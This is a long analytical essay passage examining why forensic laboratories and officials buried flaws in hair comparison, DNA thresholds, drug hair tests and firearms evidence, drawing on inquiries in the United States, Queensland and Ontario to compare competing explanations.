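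Malone testified in 1982 that hairs from a murder victim's body were "microscopically indistinguishable" from those of the defendant, Donald Gates. DNA testing exonerated Gates in 2009. The task force kept its results largely secret, and Justice Department officials failed to tell many defendants or their lawyers about questionable evidence in their cases. For years, officials blamed mistakes on rogue examiners, careless prosecutors or poor defense lawyers.

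The inspector general criticized the delays in a new report in July 2014. The FBI had taken almost five years to identify more than 60 death-row defendants whose cases involved the examiners criticized in 1997. Texas executed one of them, Benjamin Boyle, before the task force had reviewed his case. An independent scientist later found the FBI's analysis scientifically unsupportable.

When officials limited the hair inquiry to Malone, they assumed that other examiners were testifying properly. They could have checked by sampling a few transcripts from each examiner. Believing the method was sound would explain why they didn't, but so would fear of what they might find.

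### The review that began in 2012

Three exonerations between 2009 and 2012, each involving a different FBI hair examiner, made it much harder to blame one person. According to The Champion, a magazine for defense lawyers, a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report had also found no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features were. In July 2012, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

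The four organizations first agreed on what an examiner could properly say about a hair. FBI scientists and lawyers then tried the standard on 12 transcripts and wrote guidance for the rest. The FBI had used hair comparison in more than 21,000 cases, but the review covered only those in which a hair had pointed toward a person who was later convicted and no one had done DNA tests. That left about 3,000 cases, and reviewers had checked some 500 of them by March 2015.

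The joint announcement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), reported overstatements in 257 of the 268 trials (96 percent) in which examiners had testified against the defendant, and in 33 of 35 death-penalty cases. Nine of the defendants in those 33 cases had already been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had overstated their findings in testimony or in a written report.

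The 96 percent figure measures how often examiners overstated the evidence, not how often they matched the wrong hair or helped convict an innocent person. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the FBI has not published the transcripts, the names of the cases or a full account of how reviewers classified statements. But the defense organizations took part in the review, and the FBI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own errors.

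Individual dishonesty is unlikely to explain why 26 of 28 examiners made the same kind of mistake. The FBI hired the consulting firm ABS Group to find the causes, and in 2018 the firm blamed mainly weak leadership and overconfidence among laboratory managers. Examiners had no explicit criteria for when a statement went beyond the science, and they made too little use of the 1985 symposium's published proceedings. This supports the explanation that the people responsible sincerely believed in the method, although overconfidence is also easier for the FBI to accept than deliberate concealment.

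Training alone cannot explain the errors. When Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to state and local examiners in exoneration cases, they found overstatements in 39 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because they lacked complete transcripts for most cases and studied only people who were later exonerated. Still, if examiners had simply picked up the FBI's habits in its courses, the share should have been higher. Something about the FBI's own unit, such as its prestige or long apprenticeship, may have made its examiners more confident.

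Few states have reviewed their old hair cases. The main accrediting body for crime laboratories encouraged its members in 2013 to do such reviews but did not require them, according to the National Institute of Justice (2015). Cole and colleagues could identify no more than 17 states that had begun one.

### Retiring bullet-lead analysis

Bullet-lead analysis, the FBI's comparison of trace elements in bullets, had a similar weakness. In 2004, the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, found that the measurements were reliable but could not support testimony tying a bullet to a particular box. A single batch of lead could produce from thousands to millions of bullets.

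The FBI had asked for this study, which suggests it expected the technique to survive scrutiny. When it ended the testing in September 2005, it said it still "firmly supports the scientific foundation" of bullet-lead analysis. Its stated reasons for stopping were the cost of the equipment and the limited value of a match as evidence.

The statement was defensible as a description of the chemistry. But defendants had gone to prison partly because of how experts interpreted the chemistry, and the Council had rejected much of that interpretation. By defending the measurements, the FBI could retire the test without suggesting that anything was wrong with the old cases. The FBI had still not alerted the defendants when the press began covering the story in 2007.

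The 2005 announcement could have come from scientists who were proud of accurate measurements and wrote in good faith, or from a press office that wanted to avoid challenges to about 2,500 old cases. The two years that followed are harder to excuse, because the Council had already explained the problem with the testimony, and checking transcripts required no new science.

### Can sincere people keep a review secret?

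One objection to this explanation is that people who trust a test should be glad to publish the results of checking it. Justice Department officials in the 1990s withheld such results, so perhaps they did not trust hair comparison.

But they could have trusted the method and believed that Malone had misused it. If they also thought most of the defendants were guilty, publicizing errors in his cases might have looked like helping criminals attack sound convictions. Because the department left prosecutors to decide whether to tell the defense, its officials could have assumed that anyone who needed to know would find out. Neither belief would have relieved the government of its duty to disclose evidence favorable to the defense, but people can neglect a duty without thinking they have anything to hide.

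This reply becomes weaker after the 1990s. Late in that decade, Max Houck, the hair unit's first civilian examiner, changed how he testified after consulting an old statistics textbook. By 2001, the FBI had moved away from teaching examiners to cite numbers and probabilities. In 2002, Houck and Bruce Budowle published a comparison of microscope results with mitochondrial DNA, which laboratories can recover from hair without a root. The DNA results gave examiners a way to check their matches, which they had lacked, and showed that nine of 80 hairs matched under the microscope had come from someone else.

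As the belief explanation predicts, practice changed when better evidence arrived, and the FBI's scientists published some of that evidence. But once managers had changed what new juries would hear, they had good reason to worry about what earlier juries had heard, and a systematic review did not begin until 2012. According to The Independent, managers had limited what they disclosed about the problems they found, and fuller disclosure could have put convictions at risk. Houck blamed the delay on the conservatism of forensic science, the legal system's reliance on precedent, government bureaucracy and the FBI's proud culture. He said the correction could have come sooner, but that this would have cost more money and probably caused more disruption.

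## Third explanation: the warning never reaches anyone who must act

Max Houck blamed the FBI's delay partly on a bureaucracy that no one person had designed. Some scholars think organizations often bury flaws this way, without anyone deciding to. One employee notices a problem, another shortens it to a line in a summary, and the person with the power to act hears that everything is in order. This can happen even if senior officials don't fear the consequences of admitting a flaw or have much faith in the test, because they never learn that anything is wrong.

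The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, engineers found damage on a ring after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, decided the joint still had a safety margin, and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which each anomaly that people tolerate becomes the baseline for judging the next.

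She called her other mechanism structural secrecy. In a large organization, specialists know only their own part of the work, and each level of management gets a shorter briefing than the one below, so doubts tend to get left out. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but the officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

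In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that managers who dislike criticism and assume they know best tend to centralize decisions and give staff few ways to object. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The managers then hear no complaints and take this as a sign that things are going well.

If these theories explain buried flaws, an organization's files should contain clear warnings from people who could not act on them, and those in charge should be honestly surprised when the flaw comes out. Two public inquiries into a DNA laboratory in Queensland, Australia, produced enough internal records to check both predictions.

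### The 2018 threshold

A DNA laboratory measures the concentration of DNA in each sample. If it is very low, scientists can filter out some of the liquid to concentrate the DNA, which improves the chance of a usable profile. Until early 2018, the Queensland laboratory, part of the state's health department, did this automatically in serious cases for samples with between 0.001 and 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microliter. It then stopped and told police that such samples had "DNA insufficient for further processing," though police could still ask for more work on a particular sample.

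In his *Final Report* (2022), Walter Sofronoff, the retired judge who led the first inquiry, traced the decision to a misleading number. In 2015, the senior scientist Kylie Rika and three colleagues had found that 184 of 1,001 samples in this range (18 percent) gave usable profiles. Justin Howes, who led the team that reported results, later looked at 1,449 samples from 2016 and found that about 154 (10.6 percent) were successful. Only 21 of the 1,449 (1.45 percent) had added something new through the national DNA database. Howes wrote that the 1.45 percent figure was the one that mattered to police.

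The database is most useful for crimes such as burglary, where police often have no suspect. In a murder or rape, they more often compare a sample with the DNA of someone they already suspect. A match can also support a victim's account, even if everyone knows who the accused is. Rika and another senior scientist, Amanda Reeves, raised objections along these lines in January 2018. Both belonged to the management team that had to approve changes in procedure.

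Howes abandoned the project. He and the laboratory's managing scientist, Cathie Allen, instead asked police, in a paper, to choose between keeping and dropping the automatic step. Sofronoff concluded that they did this to get around their colleagues' objections. After police chose to drop the step, Allen told a colleague that police had "made the decision, without our recommendation being required."

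People then misunderstood the number as they passed it on. The superintendent who accepted the change had no scientific background and relied on an acting inspector who had none either. His successor, Inspector David Neville, read the paper that August and thought the step had "a measly 1.4% success rate." In March 2022, the health minister still believed that slightly more than 1 percent of samples would benefit from further testing. The success rate in the paper was seven times higher, but the paper presented it mainly through a pie chart showing that 89.4 percent of samples had "failed."

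The laboratory marked about 4,400 samples as insufficient in 2021. At Howes's rate of 10.6 percent, full testing would have produced about 470 usable profiles. At the 25.4 percent rate found in a later internal study, it would have produced about 1,100. These are rough estimates, because the mix of samples changes from year to year and police had some of the samples retested.

The threshold also shows how a tolerated practice can become a baseline. The laboratory began using the "insufficient" label in 2012, for property crimes only. In 2018 it extended the label to violent crimes, and Howes's draft proposed considering a higher cutoff after six months. The laboratory's own method caused some of the low readings. It typically dissolved DNA in about 100 microliters of liquid, while many other laboratories used 50, so its samples were half as concentrated. The poor results then became a reason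 not to test such samples.

### What the courts read

When a case went to court, a scientist listed the results in a witness statement. For samples below the threshold, the scientist wrote that there was insufficient DNA for analysis, or something similar. Sofronoff found in an interim report in September 2022 that this was untrue, because further work might have produced a profile.

The wording had worried scientists from the start. In November 2012, one of them suggested telling police that a usable profile was unlikely, instead of implying it was impossible. Another scientist, Emma Caunt, raised the problem again in February 2018. Howes corrected the explanation in the database that police used but left the standard wording for witness statements unchanged. The police knew that these samples could be tested further, but they did not usually tell prosecutors or defendants.

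The division of labor made mistakes hard to spot. Scientists took the next sample from a list without seeing the rest of the case, and samples below the threshold never reached the scientists who interpreted results. Nobody checked the police photographs. In December 2021, Neville sent Allen a picture of a piece of glass with a red smear. The laboratory had reported insufficient DNA, but further testing gave a full profile.

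Sofronoff thought the failures had mostly made it harder to convict guilty people. He considered a wrongful conviction possible but unlikely, and found no reason to doubt the matches the laboratory did report.

### Where each warning stopped

The inquiry's records show who received each warning about the threshold and what they did with it.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Reeves writes that the successful 10 percent could be very valuable to police | Howes drops the project and does not address the objection |
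| February 2018 | Caunt describes a case in which the new rule would have missed the defendant's DNA | Howes promises Rika a reply but never sends one |
| November 2018 | Neville reports that three of four "insufficient" samples gave profiles when retested | Allen sends his colleagues false information about the testing |
| March 2019 | Alicia Quartermain, a reporting scientist, warns that the wording is inaccurate | Howes forwards her email to another team leader, and neither acts |
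| December 2021 | Neville finds that 51 of 160 retested samples gave profiles | Allen promises a review but does not request the data until February 2022 |
| March 2022 | Rika and another scientist, Ingrid Moeller, go to Lara Keller, the acting head of the wider forensic service | Keller refers them to the department's ethics unit, which finds no suspected corruption |

Allen dismissed Neville's figures as "cherry picking," and she was partly right. Police would naturally request more work on the samples that looked most promising, so a success rate of about 32 percent could not represent the whole group. But the laboratory's own later figure of 25.4 percent shows that selection was not the main reason for the gap.

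The ethics unit admitted that it lacked the expertise to judge the science. Keller, who also lacked it, left scientific questions to Allen. In June 2022, she told the health minister that the important figures were 1.86 percent from the 2018 paper and about 5 percent from the newer study. Both figures referred to the national database. The department's acting head did not learn the relevant success rates until mid-August. He testified that officials would have responded very differently if they had known.

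This part of the record fits structural secrecy well but fits Morrison and Milliken's theory only partly. In a 2018 staff survey, just 40 percent of employees were confident that managers would take a complaint seriously. Rika told Keller that she was "scared after what happened to Amanda," referring to Reeves, who had faced hostility after questioning how the laboratory looked for sperm. Yet Rika, Quartermain and others kept raising the problem for four years, so their managers did receive warnings.

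### Project 13

Annabelle Bennett, a retired federal judge, led a second inquiry in 2023 into an older flaw. In Project 13, the laboratory had introduced an automated method of extracting DNA, which it used from 2007 to 2016. The laboratory's own tests of whether the method was fit for use showed a much lower yield. AAP's *Backlog after 'flawed' DNA testing could take years* reported that the machine recovered up to 92 percent less DNA than scientists working by hand.

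A scientist looking at one case could not have seen this. If a swab yields almost no DNA, the surface may have had little on it, or the machine may have lost most of what was there. Suppose a bloodstain would have given 0.05 nanograms per microliter when processed by hand. A 92 percent loss would leave 0.004, which is below the cutoff the laboratory adopted in 2018. Only someone who compared the machine with hand processing on similar samples could tell which had happened, and the validation had made that comparison.

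The inquiry found that the laboratory had put speed ahead of sound science under pressure to clear its cases. The laboratory processed 103,187 samples with the automated method, according to the government statement quoted by barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog. The Queensland Government (2023) accepted both of Bennett's recommendations, which concerned retesting some of these samples. It also said she had found nothing that undermined confidence in the laboratory's current work. By then, officials were reviewing 37,000 cases, and AAP reported that the backlog could take three years to clear. The state committed $170 million in response to the two inquiries, according to Forensic Science Queensland's *Commissions of inquiry*.

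### Motherisk

A flawed test in Toronto spread from medicine into the courts. The Motherisk laboratory, at the Hospital for Sick Children, tested hair for signs of drug and alcohol use. Hair keeps traces of both for months, so child-protection agencies used the results to check whether parents were telling the truth. Susan Lang, a retired appeal judge, reviewed the laboratory's work for the Ontario government in 2015. She found that between 2005 and 2015 it had tested more than 24,000 hair samples for drugs from over 16,000 people in child-protection cases.

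Until 2010, the Motherisk laboratory relied mainly on a screening test that uses antibodies to detect a drug. Antibodies can also react to similar chemicals, so forensic laboratories treat a positive result as a reason to run a more specific test. Motherisk usually skipped that second test and reported the screening result as if it were a reliable measurement. A doctor can follow up a doubtful result by talking to the patient and ordering more tests, but the result could also help a judge decide whether to take away someone's child.

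The leaders of the Motherisk laboratory had no forensic training, and Lang found that the hospital had not properly supervised the laboratory's forensic work. The hospital had reason to be careful, because a public inquiry in 2008 had exposed serious errors by Charles Smith, a pathologist there whose evidence had contributed to wrongful convictions. But a judge could assume that a famous children's hospital checked its own tests, and the hospital's managers could see Motherisk as one more clinical service.

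Parents were often the first to object, but their objections could count against them instead of prompting someone to check the test. In *Harmful Impacts* (2018), the report of a commission that examined individual cases, Judge Judith Beaman described how parents who disputed a result could appear dishonest or in denial. Few could afford an expert to challenge it.

A challenge finally succeeded in a criminal case. In October 2014, Ontario's appeal court overturned Tamara Broomfield's convictions for giving her young son cocaine, after another toxicologist criticized Motherisk's methods. The hospital at first defended the laboratory's work, but it suspended the hair tests in March 2015 and closed the laboratory the next month. In December, Lang concluded that the results had been inadequate and unreliable for use in court.

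Beaman's commission reviewed about 1,270 files and found 56, about 4 percent, in which the tests had substantially affected the outcome. That percentage reflects how often the results influenced decisions about children, not how often the tests were wrong, and agencies had other serious concerns about many of the families. The files also covered only a fraction of the people whose hair the laboratory had tested.

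### Did anyone choose this?

Sofronoff's report supports two readings of the Queensland case. The first is that the organization was the problem. Nobody above Allen needed to understand DNA, no outside specialists oversaw the laboratory, and staff had no formal way to raise a scientific concern. Sofronoff called this "a historical artifact" and said nobody was to blame for it. Similar trouble had appeared before Allen ran the laboratory. In 2005, a newspaper reported that it was using a process without proper validation and that a worried scientist had resigned. The head of the health department called much of the coverage misleading, and the minister ordered an investigation into the leak.

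In the other reading, particular people chose to stop the warnings. Sofronoff found that Allen had lied to her staff by saying that police had agreed to apply the threshold to the most urgent cases. When Neville questioned this in November 2018, Allen told his colleagues that concentrating a sample would use it all up, although the laboratory's usual method left enough for more tests. After police asked the laboratory to resume concentrating samples in urgent cases, she ordered staff to concentrate those samples fully, which did use them up. Sofronoff called this order "an act of spite."

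He also found that Allen deliberately misled the department in June 2022. The acting head had asked her how to return to the procedure used before 2018, and she described it incorrectly. She said this was an honest mistake. Her lawyers argued that she was unlikely to have lied when others could so easily find out, but Sofronoff replied that the same risk had not stopped her before. He was acting as an investigator rather than a trial judge, though the people he criticized had a chance to respond. He thought she wanted to avoid criticism, extra work, and blame for a process that might have caused miscarriages of justice, and this finding also supports the first explanation.

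Howes's role is less clear. Sofronoff decided that Howes had ignored Rika and Reeves because their objections were valid. But he also accepted that Howes was truthful in saying that stress had clouded his judgment and that he had taken the criticism partly personally. Someone under strain may partly recognize that an objection is good and still resent the person who makes it. That would be neither a calculated cover-up nor an accidental result of how the organization was structured.

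Sofronoff compared the laboratory to the Challenger disaster, quoting Richard Feynman, a physicist who had helped investigate it, rather than Vaughan. Feynman suspected that managers discouraged bad news because it threatened their plans. Vaughan thought the shuttle's managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. Feynman's account fits the threshold better, since Allen and Howes had the objections in writing. Vaughan's explains more about the officials above them, who could not tell a good answer from a bad one. An honest managing scientist could have passed on the warnings in 2018, and a superior who understood DNA might have caught the false answers long before 2022.

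Motherisk is stronger evidence that a flaw can persist without anyone hiding it. Judges, social workers and hospital managers could each rely on someone else to have checked the test, and it stayed in use for years. The hospital's leaders had less of an excuse after October 2014, when the appeal court's ruling brought the criticism to their attention. They chose to defend the results before an independent review had examined them.

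## Fourth explanation: the evaluator answers to the people who use its results

A fourth explanation is that evaluators bury flaws because they depend on the people who use their results. Child-protection agencies, for example, ordered Motherisk's hair tests, and the parents had no say in choosing the laboratory. A laboratory gets its money and work from people who want results they can use, such as police and prosecutors. When it corrects an old result, those people get extra work and may lose a case. The correction usually helps a defendant or a parent, who deals with the laboratory once and brings it no business. On this view, ownership and rules matter more than the character of whoever is in charge.

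In the cost model, the manager fears a personal loss. A manager who answers to a police chief might have nothing personal at stake and still put off a correction, because the chief sets the budget and nobody with any influence is asking for one. (Outside evaluators that need an AI developer's permission to test its models are in a similar position.)

If this explanation is right, police laboratories should bury flaws more often than independent ones, and flaws that hurt a laboratory's customers should come out sooner than flaws that help them. The Queensland case partly fits the second prediction. The DNA threshold deprived police of evidence, and a police inspector did much to expose it, though that took four years.

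### Who the experts think they work for

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested part of this idea. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defense. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The experiment shows that an employer can sway a judgment without asking for anything. However, risk scores leave more room for opinion than a chemical test does, and the experiment did not test whether experts hide flaws.

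An evaluator's funding can depend more directly on which side its results favor. Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks pointed out in *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (2013) that some states, including North Carolina, fund crime laboratories partly through fees that courts charge people who are convicted. A laboratory funded this way earns nothing extra when its work clears someone.

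The 2009 National Academy of Sciences report that criticized hair comparison also recommended that Congress offer states and cities money to remove every public crime laboratory from the control of police and prosecutors. It warned that scientists inside a police department could come to see themselves as part of the prosecution's team, and that their laboratory would have to compete with patrol cars and detectives for funds. A new federal institute was supposed to distribute the money, but Congress never created it.

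### Colorado's most productive DNA scientist

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation employs both detectives and the scientists who test evidence for police across the state. Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked in its DNA laboratory for 29 years and had a reputation for finishing more cases than anyone else.

One step in her job was to measure how much DNA a sample contained. An instrument copies the DNA repeatedly and records the cycle at which the signal crosses a set level. Software calculates the quantity from that cycle number, so a record should never contain one figure without the other. The scientist then exports the figures to a spreadsheet. Each batch also includes a reagent blank, which holds the chemicals but no sample. If DNA shows up in the blank, something may have contaminated the batch, and the scientist has to find out what.

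Woods deleted figures that would have called for more work. They disappeared from her spreadsheet but remained in the instrument's own files. When the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2024) compared the two, it found blanks missing either the quantity or the cycle number, and samples missing the entire row for male DNA. According to JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026), Woods reported finding no male DNA in more than 30 sexual assault cases when the samples needed further analysis.

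Woods's tampering was misconduct rather than a flaw in the method, because the procedure would have worked if she had followed it. But the laboratory's routine reviews missed her tampering for years and could have missed another scientist's, so the bureau also began auditing the work of its other current and former DNA scientists.

Investigators found no evidence that Woods had invented a DNA match, according to The Colorado Sun. Her lawyer said in 2024 that she had never falsely reported an incriminating match or given false testimony that led to a wrongful conviction. But leaving out DNA can hurt either side, by protecting the attacker in a rape case or hiding a sign that someone else was at the scene of a murder.

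This complicates the argument about customers. Police and rape victims would have gained a great deal from an early correction, but they had no way to know they needed one, because a detective who reads "no male DNA" cannot tell a true negative from a deleted result.

### The warnings in 2014 and 2018

In 2014, a colleague reported doubts about Woods's work to the laboratory's technical leader, who did not order a deeper review. Colorado Politics' *State crime lab debacle had earlier warnings of misconduct* (2024) describes another colleague who saw Woods throw away fingernail clippings that were almost certainly evidence. That colleague, who was on probation and thought of Woods as the laboratory's "golden child," kept quiet. In 2017, the same colleague found 11 manipulations in one batch and began avoiding reviews of Woods's work.

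The clearest warning came on July 23, 2018, when a scientist reviewing Woods's work on an old homicide took the data straight from the instrument and saw that values were missing from the spreadsheet. According to notes from the time, quoted in the bureau's internal affairs report, *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), Woods had seen a value that called for another step and deleted it because she "didn't want to go back."

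Managers took Woods off casework and required her to get counseling. She was back by early November, while the review was still open. A manager closed it in June 2021, after a supervisor confirmed that nothing similar had happened since 2018. The bureau later found anomalies from as early as 2008 and as late as 2023, so a check of the instrument's files should have turned up some of them.

In September 2023, an intern was studying whether certain swabs from sexual assault kits were worth testing. The intern noticed that one of Woods's 2018 cases had a cycle number for male DNA but no quantity, and asked a supervisor about it. Within two weeks, the laboratory had found more than 30 cases with missing data and put Woods on leave. The intern, who had no stake in Woods's reputation, had prompted within days a review that Woods's managers had failed to carry out in nine years.

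The bureau's director never heard about the 2018 review, which fits the third explanation. But the people who knew had a reason to keep Woods working. Staff told investigators that the laboratory gave better ratings to scientists who finished more cases and that people feared losing their jobs if they fell behind. The Denver Post reported that the deputy director of forensic services had often wondered how Woods could be so efficient and had wanted her to teach new scientists to work the same way.

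An outside audit also found that the laboratory's former leaders had a "singular focus on productivity" and had created a culture of fear, according to Denver7. Police departments wanted results quickly, and the laboratory rewarded the scientist who supplied them. No published evidence suggests that police or prosecutors asked anyone to keep quiet about Woods, so her case supports only a weak form of the explanation. An independent laboratory with a backlog could have put the same pressure on its staff.

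### Who controlled the review

The structure of the system mattered more after the bureau discovered the tampering. Colorado lawmakers gave the bureau $7.4 million in early 2024, mainly to retest evidence and pay prosecutors to review old cases. The Denver Gazette later found that the bureau had spent $67,687, less than 1 percent of the money. Prosecutors had asked for only 14 retests, and the bureau had done or scheduled 11 of them at its own facility.

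The number may be this small for innocent reasons, such as the DNA not mattering to the verdict in some cases or police never charging anyone. But prosecutors largely decided whether to ask for a retest, and they might have to reopen a conviction if the result changed. Defense lawyers who wanted the bureau's withheld information had to go to court for it. The state's supreme court ruled in June 2025 that they must do so in the county where the bureau has its offices, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado justices say access to Missy Woods data must be litigated* (2025).

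The bureau also commissioned the audit of its own laboratory. In *Investigation of CBI Misconduct*, the ACLU of Colorado objected that the audit would cover only 2022 to 2024 and that the bureau's executives would oversee it. Forward Resolutions' *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025) did look back as far as 2010 on some topics, and the firm interviewed 136 staff members. But its contract did not include reviewing Woods's cases or the findings about her.

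The auditors made 52 recommendations, including a clearer separation between the laboratory and law enforcement. CPR News' *Colorado’s forensics unit need more staff, and more independence, concludes outside audit* (2025) reported that the auditors also wanted the bureau to try out an ombudsman. They concluded that the laboratory was "not an outlier" among American crime laboratories. They meant this as reassurance, but if they were right, other laboratories could miss the same kind of tampering.

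Woods pleaded guilty to four felonies on June 23, 2026: cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. Prosecutors dropped the rest of the 102 charges. By then, a court had overturned at least one murder conviction because of her work, though prosecutors wanted a retrial. In two other homicide cases, prosecutors had accepted lighter plea deals because they feared her involvement would lead to acquittals, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026). The bureau said her actions were intentional criminal fraud and did not reflect its practices.

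A judge sentenced Woods to 10 years in prison on September 8 (Bordelon, 2026, *A legacy of doubt*). That week, the bureau's director, Armando Saldate, went further than the June statement by acknowledging that the department had missed signs of the manipulation for years. He said the department had made changes to prevent a repeat (Vaccarelli, 2026, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*).

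In a November 2026 filing to the Colorado Supreme Court, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleged that supervisors learned of Woods's fraud in both 2014 and 2018 and covered it up. Investigators have found altered or deleted data in at least 1,045 of the more than 10,780 cases she worked on, or nearly one in ten. The ACLU argues that the true number may be higher because some of the instrument's original data disappeared during the delay. In cases where only the spreadsheet survives, nobody can check it against the original readings.

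*ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (Focal News, 2026) quotes a statement from the bureau that does not directly answer the allegation of a cover-up. In it, spokesperson Rob Low said the bureau had addressed the issues extensively, had confidence in its scientists, and thought the courts should deal with questions about individual cases. The record supports the ACLU's claim that supervisors had warnings. It is less clear that they meant to hide fraud in 2014, when the technical leader may have taken a single questionable test for a mistake, but by July 2018 they knew that Woods had deleted data on purpose.

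The court is due to hear arguments on January 13, 2027, according to Focal News' *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026). The case concerns a man accused of sexually assaulting a child. Woods did the first DNA analysis, but prosecutors say they no longer rely on any of her work. In August 2026, Judge Vicente Vigil dismissed the charges anyway, calling the state's conduct outrageous and accusing the bureau of initially ignoring the problem. All 23 of Colorado's elected district attorneys have asked the court to require proof that the misconduct harmed the particular defendant. The ACLU wants the state to have to prove that it didn't.

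### A university laboratory that worked for the police

The University of Illinois Chicago ran its own toxicology laboratory, so the Academy's recommendation would not have changed who ran it. But the laboratory's customers were police agencies, and it kept testing their samples until 2024 despite knowing since 2021 that its THC test was flawed.

Prosecutors in Winnebago County were told in 2024 about serious problems at the laboratory. *Discredited UIC lab manager Jennifer Bash is back on the witness stand* (Dukmasova, 2026) reports that in 2026 they still called Bash, the scientist who had managed it, to testify in two cases of driving while high. The third explanation cannot account for this, because the warning had reached them. The prosecutors may have thought that the problems did not affect these two cases. Even so, the side that wanted to use the evidence decided whether it was good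 enough.

Prosecutors do not all respond alike, so their place in the system cannot be the whole explanation. The Illinois prosecutor who exonerated 18 people in January 2025 had the same role as those in Winnebago County and the same reasons to prefer that old convictions stand. The difference must have come from something else, such as the evidence in their cases or their own sense of duty.

### Blind tests in Houston

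Houston tried something close to what the Academy recommended. After years of scandals at the police department's laboratory, the city handed the lab's work to the Houston Forensic Science Center in 2014. The center has its own board and does not answer to the police chief.

The next year, it began giving its firearms examiners blind tests. The examiners compare the microscopic marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether two items came from the same gun. They can report a match, rule one out, or call the comparison inconclusive. The center's quality staff fire guns to make mock evidence and slip it into the ordinary workload.

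Convincing mock cases are hard to make. Bullets from a crime have often passed through a person or hit a wall, while test bullets tend to be clean. One examiner recognized a mock case because the gun smelled too old. Examiners who spotted a test won a gift card. Those who wrongly called a real case a test owed the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, a dollar, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*.

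Stout and several colleagues published the first results in 2022. Across 51 mock cases, examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" in about 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite answer.

The error rate depends heavily on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Suppose an examiner makes 100 comparisons, gets 49 right and one wrong, and calls the other 50 inconclusive. The error rate is 1 percent if inconclusive answers count as correct, 2 percent if researchers leave them out, and 51 percent if they count as errors. Counting them all as errors is too harsh, because some bullets are too damaged to support a conclusion. But statistician Maria Cuellar and colleagues examined 28 studies of firearms comparison and found that many counted inconclusive answers as correct.

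Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, worked with Stout's team on a 2025 study of whether examiners behave differently when they recognize a test. Three of the 11 examiners had recognized some of the mock cases as tests. When examiners knew a case was a test, they were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive," which protected them from error. If examiners elsewhere do the same, the low error rates that prosecutors quote in court come partly from caution that disappears in real cases. Nearly all American crime laboratories use declared tests, so this caution could hide a flaw in a method even if no one intends it to.

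The study is small, and it did not randomly assign which examiners would recognize a test. The three who recognized one may have been more cautious, or the fakes they spotted may have been harder to compare. Stout has said the results might not hold for the roughly 900 firearms examiners nationwide. Max Guyll, another psychologist, thinks the data cannot support firm conclusions. The journal that published the study has opened an investigation after receiving complaints. Scurich said the criticisms had little substance.

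Whatever happens to the study, Houston collected and published data that could embarrass its own examiners and weaken evidence that police and prosecutors use, as one would expect if independence encourages candor. But the city created the center because of a scandal and hired people to restore trust, and they might have run blind tests even under a police chief. With only one laboratory, we cannot separate the effect of independence from that of a new start.

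### The independent laboratory in Washington, DC

Washington went further than Houston and made its laboratory independent by law. The Department of Forensic Sciences opened in 2012 as a separate city agency, with a board of outside scientists to advise it. Its first director, Max Houck, had worked in the FBI's hair unit. Experts working for prosecutors later criticized how the laboratory interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. In 2015, after that criticism, the accrediting body ordered a halt to DNA casework, and Houck resigned.

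The more serious failure involved firearms. The laboratory's examiners reported that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at the scenes of two murders in 2015. Federal prosecutors, who handle serious crimes in the city, hired outside examiners while preparing for trial. Those examiners concluded that the cartridge cases came from two different guns.

The laboratory then had its own staff re-examine the comparison. According to auditors working for the prosecutors, managers mishandled the disagreement and took steps to change the new examiners' conclusions. The laboratory reported the comparison as inconclusive, which hid that its own staff now disagreed with the original match. The accrediting body suspended the laboratory in April 2021 and later withdrew its accreditation. The director resigned, and the laboratory did not regain accreditation for DNA and drug testing until the end of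 2023.

Independence from the police did not prevent a cover-up. A laboratory that doesn't report to a police chief still has a reputation to protect, and its managers can still lose their jobs. The first explanation accounts for their behavior better than the fourth.

The laboratory's main customers exposed the problem, which also counts against a simple version of the fourth explanation. A false match can destroy a murder case if the defense finds the mistake first, so prosecutors had reason to check. They also had money to hire experts, as few defendants do. The laboratory's independence may even have helped, though not in the way the Academy had in mind, because prosecutors are probably more willing to investigate an outside agency than a laboratory they regard as part of their own team.

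### What the rules require

Most crime laboratories already have a duty to deal with flawed work. To be accredited, they generally follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. When work does not meet requirements, the 2017 edition requires a laboratory to judge how serious the problem is, analyze its effect on earlier results and, "where necessary," notify the customer and recall the work.

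In forensic science, the customer is usually the police department or prosecutor who sent the evidence. The standard does not require the laboratory to tell the defendant about a problem, and its confidentiality rules can discourage the laboratory from doing so. According to the Colorado auditors' glossary, an accredited laboratory does not disclose information about a case without the consent of whoever submitted the evidence, usually the police. American prosecutors must tell the defense about problems, but they can only pass on what they have been told.

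Texas and England have added an official body that laboratories must report to.

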